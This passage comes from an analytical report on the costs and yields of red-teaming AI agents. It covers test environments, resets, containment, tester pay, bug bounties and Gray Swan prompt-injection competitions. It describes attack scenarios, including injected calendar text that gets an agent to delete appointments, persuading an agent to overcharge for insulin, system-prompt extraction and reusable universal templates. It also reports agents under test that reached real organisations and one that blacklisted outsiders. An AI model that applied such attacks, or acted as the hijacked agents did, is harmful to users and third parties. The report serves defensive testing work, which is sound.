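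If each of the 33 tasks and goals took OSWorld's average of 4.9 hours to build, the whole set would take about 160 hours, or 22 minutes per scenario. But the 432 scenarios involve only nine user tasks. A tester who finds a weakness in one combination will often find it again in similar ones, and the organiser will remove those repeat findings as duplicates. Combining parts therefore reduces build time per scenario more than build time per finding.

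Software can now build some environments cheaply. *WebAnything* (2026) describes a system that automatically recreates websites at a recorded mean cost of about $2.63 a site and a median of $1.60. These figures exclude some model calls and the computing needed to run browsers. Of the 85 sites in that set, 59 passed the project's checks.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates the user's task, the attack, the files and the working web pages together. It reports a generation cost of at most $0.10 per successful attack. The system tests each case on an agent and keeps it only if the attack works, so the surviving cases are biased towards weaknesses that one model has already shown. Manual testers could discard the generated attacks and use the environments.

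Most of the remaining cost is human labor. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots, proposes that automation tends to move costs into validation and repair rather than eliminate them. Its assessment is qualitative because few benchmark papers publish comparable budgets or hours. The same shift seems likely for websites. If a person paid $100 an hour spends one hour checking a generated site, the check costs 38 times as much as the site.

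### Why every change needs a reset

An agent that sends an email, deletes a file or stores a note changes the starting point of the next trial, which may make the next result wrong in either direction. The agent could read the remains of an earlier attack and become more cautious, or a checking program could record a successful attack that never happened. Li and colleagues guard against the second error when they generate new cases. If an attack is supposed to delete a file that is already missing, the program would count a success even if the agent ignored the attack. Skipping a reset creates the same error in a scenario that was sound when it was built.

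A trial that changes nothing needs no reset, but the organiser would have to inspect the environment to confirm that nothing changed. If resets are automatic, running one every time is simpler. *RedTeamCUA* runs each test three times, so running all 864 tests on one agent would take 2,592 fresh starts (864 × 3).

The usual way to reset a virtual machine is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state. A separate snapshot for each task would take gigabytes of storage, so OSWorld starts from a shared one and then runs commands that copy in the task's files and open the right programs. Li and colleagues similarly keep a prepared container for each type of agent and swap only the files and web pages between cases.

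The websites in OSWorld 2.0 store their contents separately for each user, identified by a browser cookie. Resetting one user deletes only that user's data and uploads. Several testers can therefore share a site without seeing each other's attacks or waiting for each other's trials to end, and the organiser doesn't have to pay to run a separate copy for each tester.

None of these reset methods works fully on live accounts. Restoring an agent's machine does not restore a mailbox held by an email provider, delete a message someone has received, or withdraw a public post. After one of Shapira and colleagues' agents wiped the email client during a single trial, reinstalling it meant repeating part of the setup work. Those agents could also rewrite their own memory and operating instructions, so a full reset would have to restore these files too.

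Sometimes the organiser chooses not to reset the environment between trials. An agent that runs for two weeks and remembers its conversations can show certain failures only if nobody clears its memory. The trials are then no longer independent, because a conversation on day three may contribute to a break on day ten. A sensible compromise is to save a copy of the environment at the end of each day, so that testers can return to the state in which a break occurred and try to reproduce it.

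### Isolation

A successful attack makes the agent do something harmful, so the test environment has to contain the harm. A virtual machine protects the tester's computer but not the rest of the internet. *RedTeamCUA* uses OSWorld partly because its virtual machines isolate the host, and adds its own copies of websites because OSWorld's browser could reach live ones.

Full isolation makes a test environment less realistic. Yuan and colleagues let agents search and browse the open web. They renamed most of their stand-in sites, partly to keep an agent that closed a tab from going to the real Gmail. Li and colleagues redirect the web addresses used in a scenario to a service inside the test system, where an imitation email program records outgoing messages without delivering them. Tool results that consist only of text need the least protection, because the agent's actions don't affect anything.

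Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on isolated machines, away from personal computers, and could choose which services the agents could access. The test still attracted attention from strangers, though no serious harm followed. The agents had real email accounts, and one posted about an incident on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Acquaintances outside the laboratory later told the researchers that another agent had put theirs on a list of offenders.

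In other, far more serious failures in 2026, agents under test reached real organisations through misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July, and on 31 August it described the pauses that followed. Containment therefore needs its own paid time in the budget. An engineer has to decide which addresses the agent may contact, confirm that the environment blocks all others, and repeat the check after every change to the set-up. The test accounts need passwords that work only within the test. During the campaign, somebody with the authority to stop a run has to watch outgoing connections.

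Suppose the engineer spends 30 hours on this before the campaign and then half an hour a day for 20 days. At $100 an hour, those 40 hours cost $4,000, or $10 a trial over 400 trials. The hours are assumptions, and an agent with hacking skills would need far more supervision than an email assistant.

A pause can cost more than the precautions. If four salaried testers stop for two weeks and have no other work, the organiser pays for 320 idle hours, or $32,000. The $4,000 of containment therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a pause by at least 12.5 percentage points. Preventing harm to the organisations that the agent reaches is the more important reason to spend the money, and this calculation leaves it out.

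### Spreading the cost over trials

The building cost per trial falls as the organiser runs more trials in the same environment. The manual reset in the table takes ten minutes at $100 an hour, as in the slowest of the three trials estimated earlier. That trial's estimate of t already includes the reset cost, so adding it separately would count it twice.

| Trials in a $20,000 environment | Building cost per trial | Manual reset per trial | Together |
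|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200.00 | $16.67 | $216.67 |
| 400 | $50.00 | $16.67 | $66.67 |
| 1,600 | $12.50 | $16.67 | $29.17 |

In the invented campaign, labour and model time cost $52 per trial. With 100 trials, the environment costs nearly four times that per trial. With 1,600 trials, resetting the environment by hand costs more than building it did. Suppose that 40 hours of programming, or $4,000, would cut each reset from ten minutes to one. That would save $15 a trial and pay for itself after 267 trials, so it would be a poor investment for the smallest campaign but a very good one for the largest.

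A small campaign would probably do better with five or ten scenarios, or with borrowed ones, than with many new ones. At OSWorld's average cost, $20,000 buys 41 scenarios, but 100 trials would allow only two or three attempts at each, and few testers could learn much about an unfamiliar agent in so few attempts. Public competitions run far more trials. By our calculation, the 2026 event averaged about 6,600 chats for each of its 41 scenarios, spread over 13 models. Even an expensive scenario costs little per trial at that volume.

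These calculations assume the environment remains useful for all the planned trials. It may no longer be useful if known attacks stop working. Li and colleagues ran two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. They conclude that these benchmarks are out of date for the newest kinds of agent.

In manual red-teaming, an environment may still be useful after its stored attacks stop working, because people can write new ones, as CAISI's red-teamers did with great success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before replacing an environment, an organiser should let skilled testers spend a day or two trying new attacks in it.

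A better reason to retire an environment is that agents no longer work the way it assumes. Li and colleagues point out that many tests give the agent purpose-made functions for each application, whereas the personal assistants they study usually operate Gmail or GitHub through a command line or a web page. The old environment may still run without errors, but an agent's failure in it may have little to do with the product people use.

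Publishing an environment can also shorten its useful life, because developers can train their models on the scenarios. Yuan and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the team's self-hosted sites. Dziemian and colleagues released the software and scenarios from the competition but kept most of the successful attacks private. They aim to hold a new competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

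If a $20,000 environment lasts only one quarter and a team runs 100 trials in that time, the environment costs $200 per trial. If half of that money went into shared websites and reset software that still work, the team could replace only the scenarios for $10,000, or $100 for each of the next 100 trials.

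## What testers are paid: wages, contracts, prizes and bounties

In the cost identity, w is the cost of one tester-hour. Organisers who pay by the hour know w from the start. Those who buy a fixed engagement, hold a competition or offer a bounty pay for a report, a leaderboard place or an accepted vulnerability. Converting these prices to an hourly rate requires the number of hours the testers worked, which most organisers don't ask for.

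These arrangements also differ in who pays for failed trials, which make up most of the work.

| Arrangement | What the organiser pays for | Who bears the labour cost of failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and hourly contractors | Time | The organiser |
| Fixed engagement | An agreed scope and a report | The organiser up to the hours allowed for in the price, then the contractor |
| Prize competition | Rank or breaks | The entrants |
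| Bug bounty | Accepted reports | The researchers |

### Hourly pay and fixed engagements

Testers on hourly pay earn the same whether a trial fails or succeeds. They have no financial reason to hide failures or choose easy targets, so their records are probably the most useful for calculating yields. The organiser risks paying a month of wages and getting no findings.

The seven experts in *Render Before Reading* cost about $139 an hour ($20,000 for 144 hours), though they earned less if the total also covered model use or other expenses. If the invented campaign paid $139 an hour instead of $100, with the same set-up cost, its cost per finding would rise from $2,425 to about $3,060. However, the $139 rate comes from one project, which is weak evidence for a budget, and specialists in security, medicine or finance may charge very different rates.

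Dividing an employee's salary by working hours underestimates the cost of an hour of testing. For example, a tester who earns $180,000 a year, and whose employer spends another 30 per cent on taxes, benefits and equipment, would cost $138 an hour over 1,700 working hours. If the tester spends only 60 per cent of those hours on red-teaming, each hour of testing costs $229. The $229 figure is appropriate if the employer hired the person only for red-teaming, and the $138 figure if the remaining hours go to other useful work.

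Subject experts can cost less if they only check breaks. In the invented campaign, checking takes 30 hours and the trials take 100. Paying an expert $250 an hour for the checking would add $4,500 to the total, or about $560 per finding. Having experts run the trials too would add another $15,000, or $1,875 per finding, which would make sense only if the attacks required their knowledge.

In a fixed engagement, the contractor agrees to test a system and deliver a report for a set price. If a contractor quotes $26,000 for an expected 200 hours, the planned rate is $130 an hour. If the agent proves difficult and the work takes 300 hours, the contractor earns about $87 an hour and the client's bill stays the same. Contractors usually add a margin to the price to cover this risk.

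A contractor can also limit the loss by stopping as soon as the work satisfies the contract. The client might then receive two findings without knowing whether the agent resisted 50 other attacks or 500. To calculate findings per hour or per trial, the client needs the contractor to report the hours worked and all trials, including the failed ones.

### What competitions paid per break

The organisers of the 2025 agent competition offered $171,800 in prizes. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half of this ($86,000) was for the entrants with the most breaks. Another $45,000 was to be shared among entrants in proportion to their breaks, and $5,000 was for 50 newcomers who achieved their first break. A further $25,800 funded $300 bounties, each for the first person to break a particular model on every target behaviour in that stage of the contest. The remaining $10,000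 was for people who found agents refusing harmless requests.

The last three rows of the table are calculated by dividing each competition's prize money by the totals in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* for 2025 and in Dziemian and colleagues for 2026.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Trials | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
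| Breaks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per participant | $86 | $86 |
| Prize money per break | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Prize money per trial | $0.10 | $0.15 |

Leaving out the $10,000 for harmless requests that an agent refuses, which aren't breaks, lowers the 2025 figure to $2.61 per break. The 2026 figure may also be too high, because the $40,000 may have paid for some of the breaks that Dziemian and colleagues left out of their final reporting, which were exact duplicates and results from a pilot wave.

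The match at $86 per participant is probably a coincidence, since organisers set the prize pool before they know how many people will enter. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) offered $10,000 for attacks on an email assistant, all of it for the top four teams. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 registered entrants, which works out to about $16 in prize money per entrant. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos: A New $100K Agentic Security Challenge* (2026), unrelated to the paper of the same name, announced a game with prizes of $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000. Each prize was for a single top scorer, so at most three players could win money.

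Earnings per break also varied widely around the average. In the 2025 competition, all the breaks in the first two waves shared one $15,000 pool, so each would earn $5 if there were 3,000 breaks but only $1 if there were 15,000. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted. If this limit applied separately to each of the three $15,000 pools, at least 17,000 of the 62,000 breaks earned nothing from them.

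Gray Swan (2025) published the total winnings of the ten highest-ranked entrants. Together they received $53,711.57 for 8,955 breaks, or about $6.00 per break. The top five had 924 breaks each, but their winnings ranged from $3,659.36 to $9,262.44, or $3.96 to $10.02 per break. The highest earner ranked fourth. Since 924 is 44 scenarios times 21 models, these five had probably broken almost everything available, and only speed separated them in the ranking.

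Competitions also pay many people for finding the same weakness. Each entrant could score only once per combination of model and scenario, but any number of entrants could score on the same one. Participants broke all 968 combinations (22 models × 44 scenarios). The prize money comes to about $177 per combination, 64 times the prize money per break. The amount per distinct finding may be higher still, because one universal attack can break many combinations.

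### Why prizes are not wages

Neither competition's published results include the hours entrants spent. The table shows what three possible amounts of time would imply for entrants in the 2025 competition.

| Entrant | Prize money | Hourly rate at 5 hours | At 20 hours | At 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | $86 | $17.20 | $4.30 | $1.08 |
| Average prize-winner | $1,067 | $213 | $53 | $13 |
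| Average member of the top ten | $5,371 | $1,074 | $269 | $67 |
| Highest earner | $9,262 | $1,852 | $463 | $116 |

The highest rates in the table are not believable. The highest earner would have needed a break every 19 seconds, with no failures, to make 924 in five hours. The successful trials alone would take 77 hours at five minutes each, the fastest of the three cases estimated earlier. Some trials were surely faster, because an entrant can paste a working attack into another scenario in seconds. But failed trials also took time, so 80 hours seems a more reasonable guess than 20 for anyone in the top ten.

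In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft interviewed the highest earner, who competed as Clovis Mint. Mint recalled spending what he thought was several hours on one model with an approach that kept failing, then starting again with a different idea and breaking the model in 10 minutes. If "several" means three hours, the break cost about $317 of labour at $100 an hour, or $17 counting only the successful approach.

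Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8 per cent of the participants. Entrants had to earn at least $100 in total to be paid, and smaller amounts carried over to future competitions. In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. If they also received 88 per cent of the prize money, they averaged $704 each and the other 414 averaged less than $12.

Many of these people presumably entered for more than the cash. The top ten in 2025 also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Croft writes that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen winners of its competitions, including Clovis Mint. A chance at a job may be worth far more to an entrant than $86, and it costs the organiser little. A company without the same reputation might have to offer larger prizes to attract equally good testers.

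Suppose 2,000 people spent an average of 20 hours each on the 2025 competition. Paying them $100 an hour would have cost $4 million, about 23 times the prize money, or $65 per break. The labour would have cost $1 million, or $16 per break, if they had averaged 5 hours, and $16 million, or $258 per break, if they had averaged 80.

These totals overstate what a professional campaign would cost. Nobody would hire 2,000 testers to break the same scenarios repeatedly, and experienced staff would need fewer trials to find the main weaknesses. Many entrants were also beginners, whose time would cost less than $100 an hour. But even at $20 an hour and 5 hours each, the entrants' labour would have cost $200,000, more than all the prizes combined.

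Prize money also leaves out the organiser's other costs, such as writing the scenarios, running the website, and providing the models for every trial, including the failures. With 1.8 million trials, the model cost in 2025 would have exceeded the prize money if each trial cost more than about 9.5 cents. The UK AI Security Institute provided funding and reviewed all the appeals, so its staff did some of the judging. The figure of $2.77 per break covers only prizes, and an organiser budgeting for a similar competition would need to add these other costs.

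### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays researchers for reports that the company accepts. Unlike a competition, it usually has no fixed pool of prize money, so the company's spending depends on how many valid reports arrive. Researchers are not paid for failed trials or rejected reports, although the company still has to pay someone to read the rejected ones.

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 with agent failures as a central category. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and include clear recommendations for dealing with it. OpenAI decides the final amount. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its content rules.

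Actual payments can be much smaller than the maximum. A few days after the launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported that the programme had rewarded two vulnerabilities, paying an average of $500. Two rewards are too few to establish a typical price, but OpenAI's older bounty for conventional security flaws has a longer record. Its top reward was $100,000, while payouts over the previous three months averaged $590.95.

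Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, pays more for serious agent failures. At launch, the highest base reward was $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini apps. SecurityWeek reports that the same kind of attack on a standard product, such as Google's coding agent Jules, earned up to $15,000. Multipliers can raise a reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

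Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities in the consumer versions of its assistant. The reward depends on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. For a critical flaw that lets an attacker manipulate the model's responses, Microsoft pays $8,000 for a high-quality report but $2,000 for a low-quality one. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw. If an attack fits several categories, the researcher receives only the highest award.

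The extra $6,000 for a high-quality report pays for part of the checking work, v in the cost identity. If better evidence and a clearer explanation take five more hours, the researcher earns $1,200 an hour for that work. Microsoft's engineers also save time because they don't have to reconstruct the attack.

Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces and schools, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Only participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event could earn rewards, and Microsoft paid nothing for flaws of moderate severity. The consumer programme pays up to $5,000 for moderate flaws.

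Quinn reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a different kind of failure, a verified universal jailbreak, which is an attack that defeats a model's safety measures across many requests. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. These amounts are much higher than OpenAI's $7,500 for an agent failure, but they are a poor guide to the price of a single hijacked agent because one universal jailbreak can take the place of many separate breaks.

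Many failures that count as breaks in a competition would earn no bounty. In the 2025 competition, entrants could score by getting an agent to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. Microsoft typically pays nothing for reports of such leaks, or of prompt injections that affect only the attacker. It also generally excludes publicly known vulnerabilities and types of flaw for which it is already investigating a broad fix. An accepted bounty report is therefore closer to a finding than to a break.

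A company's total bounty spending says little about what it pays for findings in agents unless agents are reported separately from other products. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers $20 million in one year, or about $35,600 each. At its Zero Day Quest event, Microsoft awarded over $2.3 million and received over 700 reports, or roughly $3,300 per report. Both averages include conventional software flaws, and the second counts all reports, whether or not Microsoft accepted them.

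The earlier time estimates roughly show whether a bounty is worth a researcher's effort. In the middle case, a trial takes 32 minutes and confirming a break takes an hour and a half. At the 2026 competition's average success rate, a researcher would need about 31 trials to find one break, or about 18 hours including confirmation. A $500 bounty would then pay about $28 an hour, and a $7,500 bounty would pay about $417 an hour.

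Against the most resistant model in that competition, the same researcher would need about 200 trials and 108 hours. The $500 reward would pay less than $5 an hour, and $7,500 would pay $69. A researcher who wanted $100 an hour would need a reward of about $10,800, even if the company accepted the first report. Someone who reuses a known attack or automates part of the work could accept a smaller reward. A company that makes its agent harder to break should expect fewer reports unless it also raises the reward, so a drop in reports would not by itself prove that the agent is safe.

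Besides the reward, the company pays for the time spent reviewing reports, including those it rejects. Suppose it receives 20 reports for each one it accepts, and an engineer spends half an hour on each report at $100 an hour. The review costs $1,000, so a finding with a $500 reward costs the company $1,500. Publishing a precise list of what won't be rewarded can lower that cost, because researchers will submit fewer ineligible reports.

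## Yield in public prize competitions

Competition organisers can count every trial because they host them all, whereas a company that runs a bug bounty sees only the reports that researchers send in. Gray Swan has published the number of trials and breaks for two large competitions in attacking agents, and these figures are probably the best public evidence on yield. Participants needed about 29 trials per break in 2025 and about 31 in 2026. The competitions used different models, scenarios and criteria for success, so the next one could easily produce a very different average.

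### The 2025 competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one direct scenario, the agent was allowed to charge at most $35 for a vial of insulin, and the participant had to talk it into selling 1,250 vials at $350 or more. In one indirect scenario, the participant had to write a description of a local event that would make a calendar assistant delete all of the user's appointments for 2025.

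New scenarios appeared every week in four waves, and the platform hid the models' names. Gray Swan required participants to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the competition ended. Programs, panels of three language models, or both judged each submission, and a stronger model reviewed appeals before they reached a person.

Gray Swan's published results for each model add up to 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 trials, or 3.5 per cent. Trials per break ranged from about 15 for Llama 3.3 70B, the least resistant model, to about 68 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, the most resistant. Zou's talk on the organiser's results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a slightly higher yield of one violation every 25 chats.

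Participants tried more often to break the resistant models. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet received about 229,000 trials between them, while the two easiest models received about 142,000. The main ranking probably encouraged this, since repeat breaks earned no points, so anyone who had finished with the easy models had to move on to the hard ones. Weighting every model equally would lower the average only slightly, from 29 trials per break to 27.

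OpenAI's o3 was added near the end of the competition, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then, participants had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that had worked on other models. A developer who enters a model late in a competition should expect more breaks per trial than one who enters it on the first day.

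### Why the same competition also has a 12.7 per cent success rate

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives average success rates of 12.7 per cent overall, 5.7 per cent for direct injection and 27.1 per cent for indirect injection. These are higher than the 3.5 per cent found by dividing breaks by trials because the paper divides breaks by user sessions instead. It doesn't define a session or give the number of sessions.

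The two rates must have different denominators. A rate of 12.7 per cent over 1.8 million trials would mean about 228,000 breaks, nearly four times as many as participants made. If the 62,137 breaks are the numerator for both rates, there were about 489,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 trials each. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages and may give equal weight to models or scenarios with very different numbers of sessions.

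The 27.1 per cent figure means about four sessions per indirect break, not four trials, because each session may contain several trials. In the 2026 competition, which consisted entirely of indirect injection, participants needed 31 trials per break.

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often per session as direct attacks, yet Clovis Mint, one of the top testers, told Croft that the indirect ones were much harder. Both could be true if beginners mostly tried direct attacks, or if people made more attempts in each indirect session.

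Tests of a newer model show a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. OpenAI's automated red-teaming model wrote the direct attacks, so the direct-attack rate does not show how many attempts a person would need to succeed.

### The 2026 competition

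The second competition lasted three weeks, and Gray Swan published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants attacked 13 models using only indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the four scenarios of a pilot wave, so the results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios. After removing exact duplicates, they report 271,588 trials, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks.

On average, people submitted one trial in four, so a break took about 31 trials and 8 submissions. The number of trials is the right figure for estimating labour.

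The yields below are calculated from the published success rates.

| Target | Breaks per 100 trials | Trials per break |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 12 |
| All models, coding | 2.51 | 40 |
| All models, computer use | 3.13 | 32 |
| All models, tool use | 4.82 | 21 |

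The averages for the three kinds of task hide large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in computer use, where participants needed only about 6 trials per break. Without those scenarios, it would still have been the easiest model to break, but by a much smaller margin. Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use (about 91 trials per break) than in tool use (about 167). Every other model was most vulnerable in tool use.

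Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents may have been harder to break because their scenarios used conversations from real coding tools, and these realistic conversations looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, artificial scenarios overstate the yield, and an organiser who pays for a realistic environment should also expect to pay for more trials per break.

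These numbers also depend on the definition of a break. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its final reply met the other criteria, such as concealment, only 23.7 per cent of the time. Without those criteria, participants would have needed about 47 trials per break instead of 200. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number would have fallen from 12 to about 6. These estimates are approximate because a few scenarios used only one of the two judges.

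### Evidence on newer models

Developers have since replaced the models used in both competitions, and comparable counts for the newer models are hard to find. Gray Swan's *Latest News* includes a 20 October 2026 announcement of a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, but no results from any agent competition after these two. CrowdStrike's $100,000 challenge was due to end on 29 September 2026.

Benchmarks with stored or automated attacks provide some evidence of yield. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-attempt rate for Opus 5 must lie between 2.0 per cent and a fifteenth of that, or between 50 and 750 attempts per success, which is too wide a range for setting a budget.

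Attempts on the same target are also not independent. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If every attempt had that chance, attackers would have succeeded within 15 attempts about 38 per cent of the time, nearly twice the reported 20.0 per cent. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some cases and almost never in others.

The same pattern is clearer in results for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. A tester who has failed 50 times on one scenario should therefore expect a below-average chance of success on the next attempt, and may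 do better to switch scenarios.

The benchmark's single-attempt rate of 4.7 per cent is about nine times the same model's rate in the competition. The competition counted every trial, including beginners' first experiments, whereas the benchmark used selected attacks.

Even the ranking of models can change between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was more resistant than its smaller relatives Terra and Luna in Schneier's figures, but it had the highest failure rate of the three in the indirect tests that TechRepublic describes. A yield from one test should not be used to budget for another without a small pilot.

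### From breaks to distinct failures

Thousands of breaks in a competition can come from the same few weaknesses. The table shows how the yield falls under stricter definitions of a result. All the ratios are calculated.

| Unit | 2025 count | Trials per unit | 2026 count | Trials per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 62,137 | 29 | 8,648 | 31 |
| Combinations of model and scenario broken | 968 | 1,857 | At most 457 | At least 594 |
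| Scenarios broken on at least one model | 44 | 40,863 | 37 | 7,340 |

The limit of 457 combinations of model and scenario comes from ten models that could be tested on all 37 scenarios and three that could be tested on only 29 because they can't process images. The true number is lower because GPT-5.1 was added halfway through and no attack succeeded against some combinations.

A developer usually cares about one model, and the count for a single model can be much smaller. Participants made about 12,000 trials against Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or about 920 trials per scenario broken. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios over about 19,600 trials, or 530 per scenario. The two models differ less than twofold by this measure, compared with 17-fold for trials per break. But participants had probably broken every scenario on Gemini long before the competition ended, after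 which further trials could not add to the count. Trials per scenario broken is therefore a misleading way to compare a model that has failed in every scenario with one that has not.

The 24 scenarios in which no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded are not necessarily safe. If participants spread their attacks evenly, each scenario received about 324. That many failed attacks is compatible with a true break rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, which is higher than the model's average of 0.5 per cent. The developer would need to test those scenarios with many more attacks before treating them as stronger than the rest.

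Some of the breaks were not real failures. In one scenario in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants had to make an agent speak French against its rules. One participant asked it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times, and the automated judge counted this as a break. In another scenario, the agent had to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated and so worth ten times the price. The organisers used a stricter judge when they later selected attacks for a benchmark. Because some of the 62,137 breaks were false, the true number of trials per break is somewhat above 29, but the organisers do not report what share was false.

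Universal attacks reduce the count further. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the 2026 simulation cluster, which covered 21 scenarios. In 2025, one template, with only the request changed each time, worked in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash (about 25 of the 44) and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. A tester with this template could record dozens of breaks in an afternoon without learning anything new about the agents.

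Still, templates that work across many scenarios account for only a small share of breaks. The five clusters that Dziemian and colleagues identified contain 117 attacks, a little over 1 per cent of all breaks. They searched for very similar texts that worked in at least three scenarios, so they would have missed reworded versions of one idea and repeated successes in a single scenario. Most of the duplication probably comes from many people breaking the same combination, and from one person breaking it repeatedly with slightly different texts.

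### Reusing attacks that already work

Attacks collected in competitions can make later testing much cheaper. The organisers of the 2025 competition selected 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. A single query broke a model in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten queries broke most models in nearly all scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* puts the model cost of these experiments at around $1,000.

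These yields are far higher than one break in 29 trials, but only because the participants had already done the expensive work of finding the attacks. They are useful for estimating the cost of retesting a known weakness or checking a new model against old attacks, but they are a poor guide to the cost of finding new weaknesses.

Attacks that break resistant models are the most useful because they also tend to work on other models. In the 2026 reruns, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A team testing several models could therefore start with the most resistant one. Each break of Opus 4.5 takes 200 trials, but the same text should also work on five to ten of the other 12 models. Counting those gives roughly 19 to 32 trials per model broken, plus a few reruns.

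Under this plan, the team may run out of money before it breaks the hardest model even once. A small team could set a limit on its trials of that model in advance and move to an easier one when it reaches the limit. The resulting breaks would also share a single attack, so the team should count them as one finding unless their causes differ.

### Why breaks keep rising with trials

In 2026, the number of breaks grew almost linearly with the number of trials for every model. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that there was "no sign of a plateau" and that more effort always produced more breaks. This is good evidence that determined attackers would have kept succeeding, but it doesn't show that they would have kept finding new kinds of failure.

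If every tester uses the same template and it works once in 30 trials, they will have 100 breaks after 3,000 trials and 200 after 6,000. Breaks rise in proportion to trials, but the testers have found only one weakness. Removing exact duplicates doesn't fix the count, because testers can change a word each time.

The published curves show signs of this kind of reuse. Breaks rose faster for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign 70B between about 4,000 and 9,000 trials, possibly because participants were reusing an effective strategy they had found. Dziemian and colleagues link the sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to participants discovering templates that worked widely. The new scenarios released in the second main wave would also have helped keep the line straight, since old attacks could succeed in them.

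Flat stretches can also be misleading. SecAlign 70B's curve levelled off for a while midway through the competition because of a temporary problem with access to the model.

A count of different strategies would be closer to what a developer wants to know. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to write more than 150,000 descriptions of the strategies in the attacks, then reduced these to 27 types. Success rates for 24 of the 27 were between 3.0 and 4.3 per cent, so the choice of strategy seems to matter much less than the choice of model. But several strategies may exploit the same weakness, so counting strategies may overstate the number of weaknesses.

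Organisers could use the Good-Turing method to estimate the rate of new findings. They would sort the breaks into distinct weaknesses, count the weaknesses that had appeared exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of breaks. The result is the approximate chance that the next break will reveal a new weakness. If 100 breaks came from 20 weaknesses and 6 of those had appeared only once, the chance would be about 6 per cent. At 31 trials per break, finding the next new weakness would then take about 520 trials.

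The estimate assumes that testers keep working in the same way and that someone can sort the breaks reliably. Sorting 100 breaks takes time, but an organiser would learn much more about when to stop from doing so than from the total number of breaks.

### How much depends on the best testers

The 50 most active people in 2026 accounted for roughly 88 per cent of both trials and breaks. They averaged about 4,800 trials and 152 breaks each, compared with 79 trials and 2.5 breaks for everyone else.

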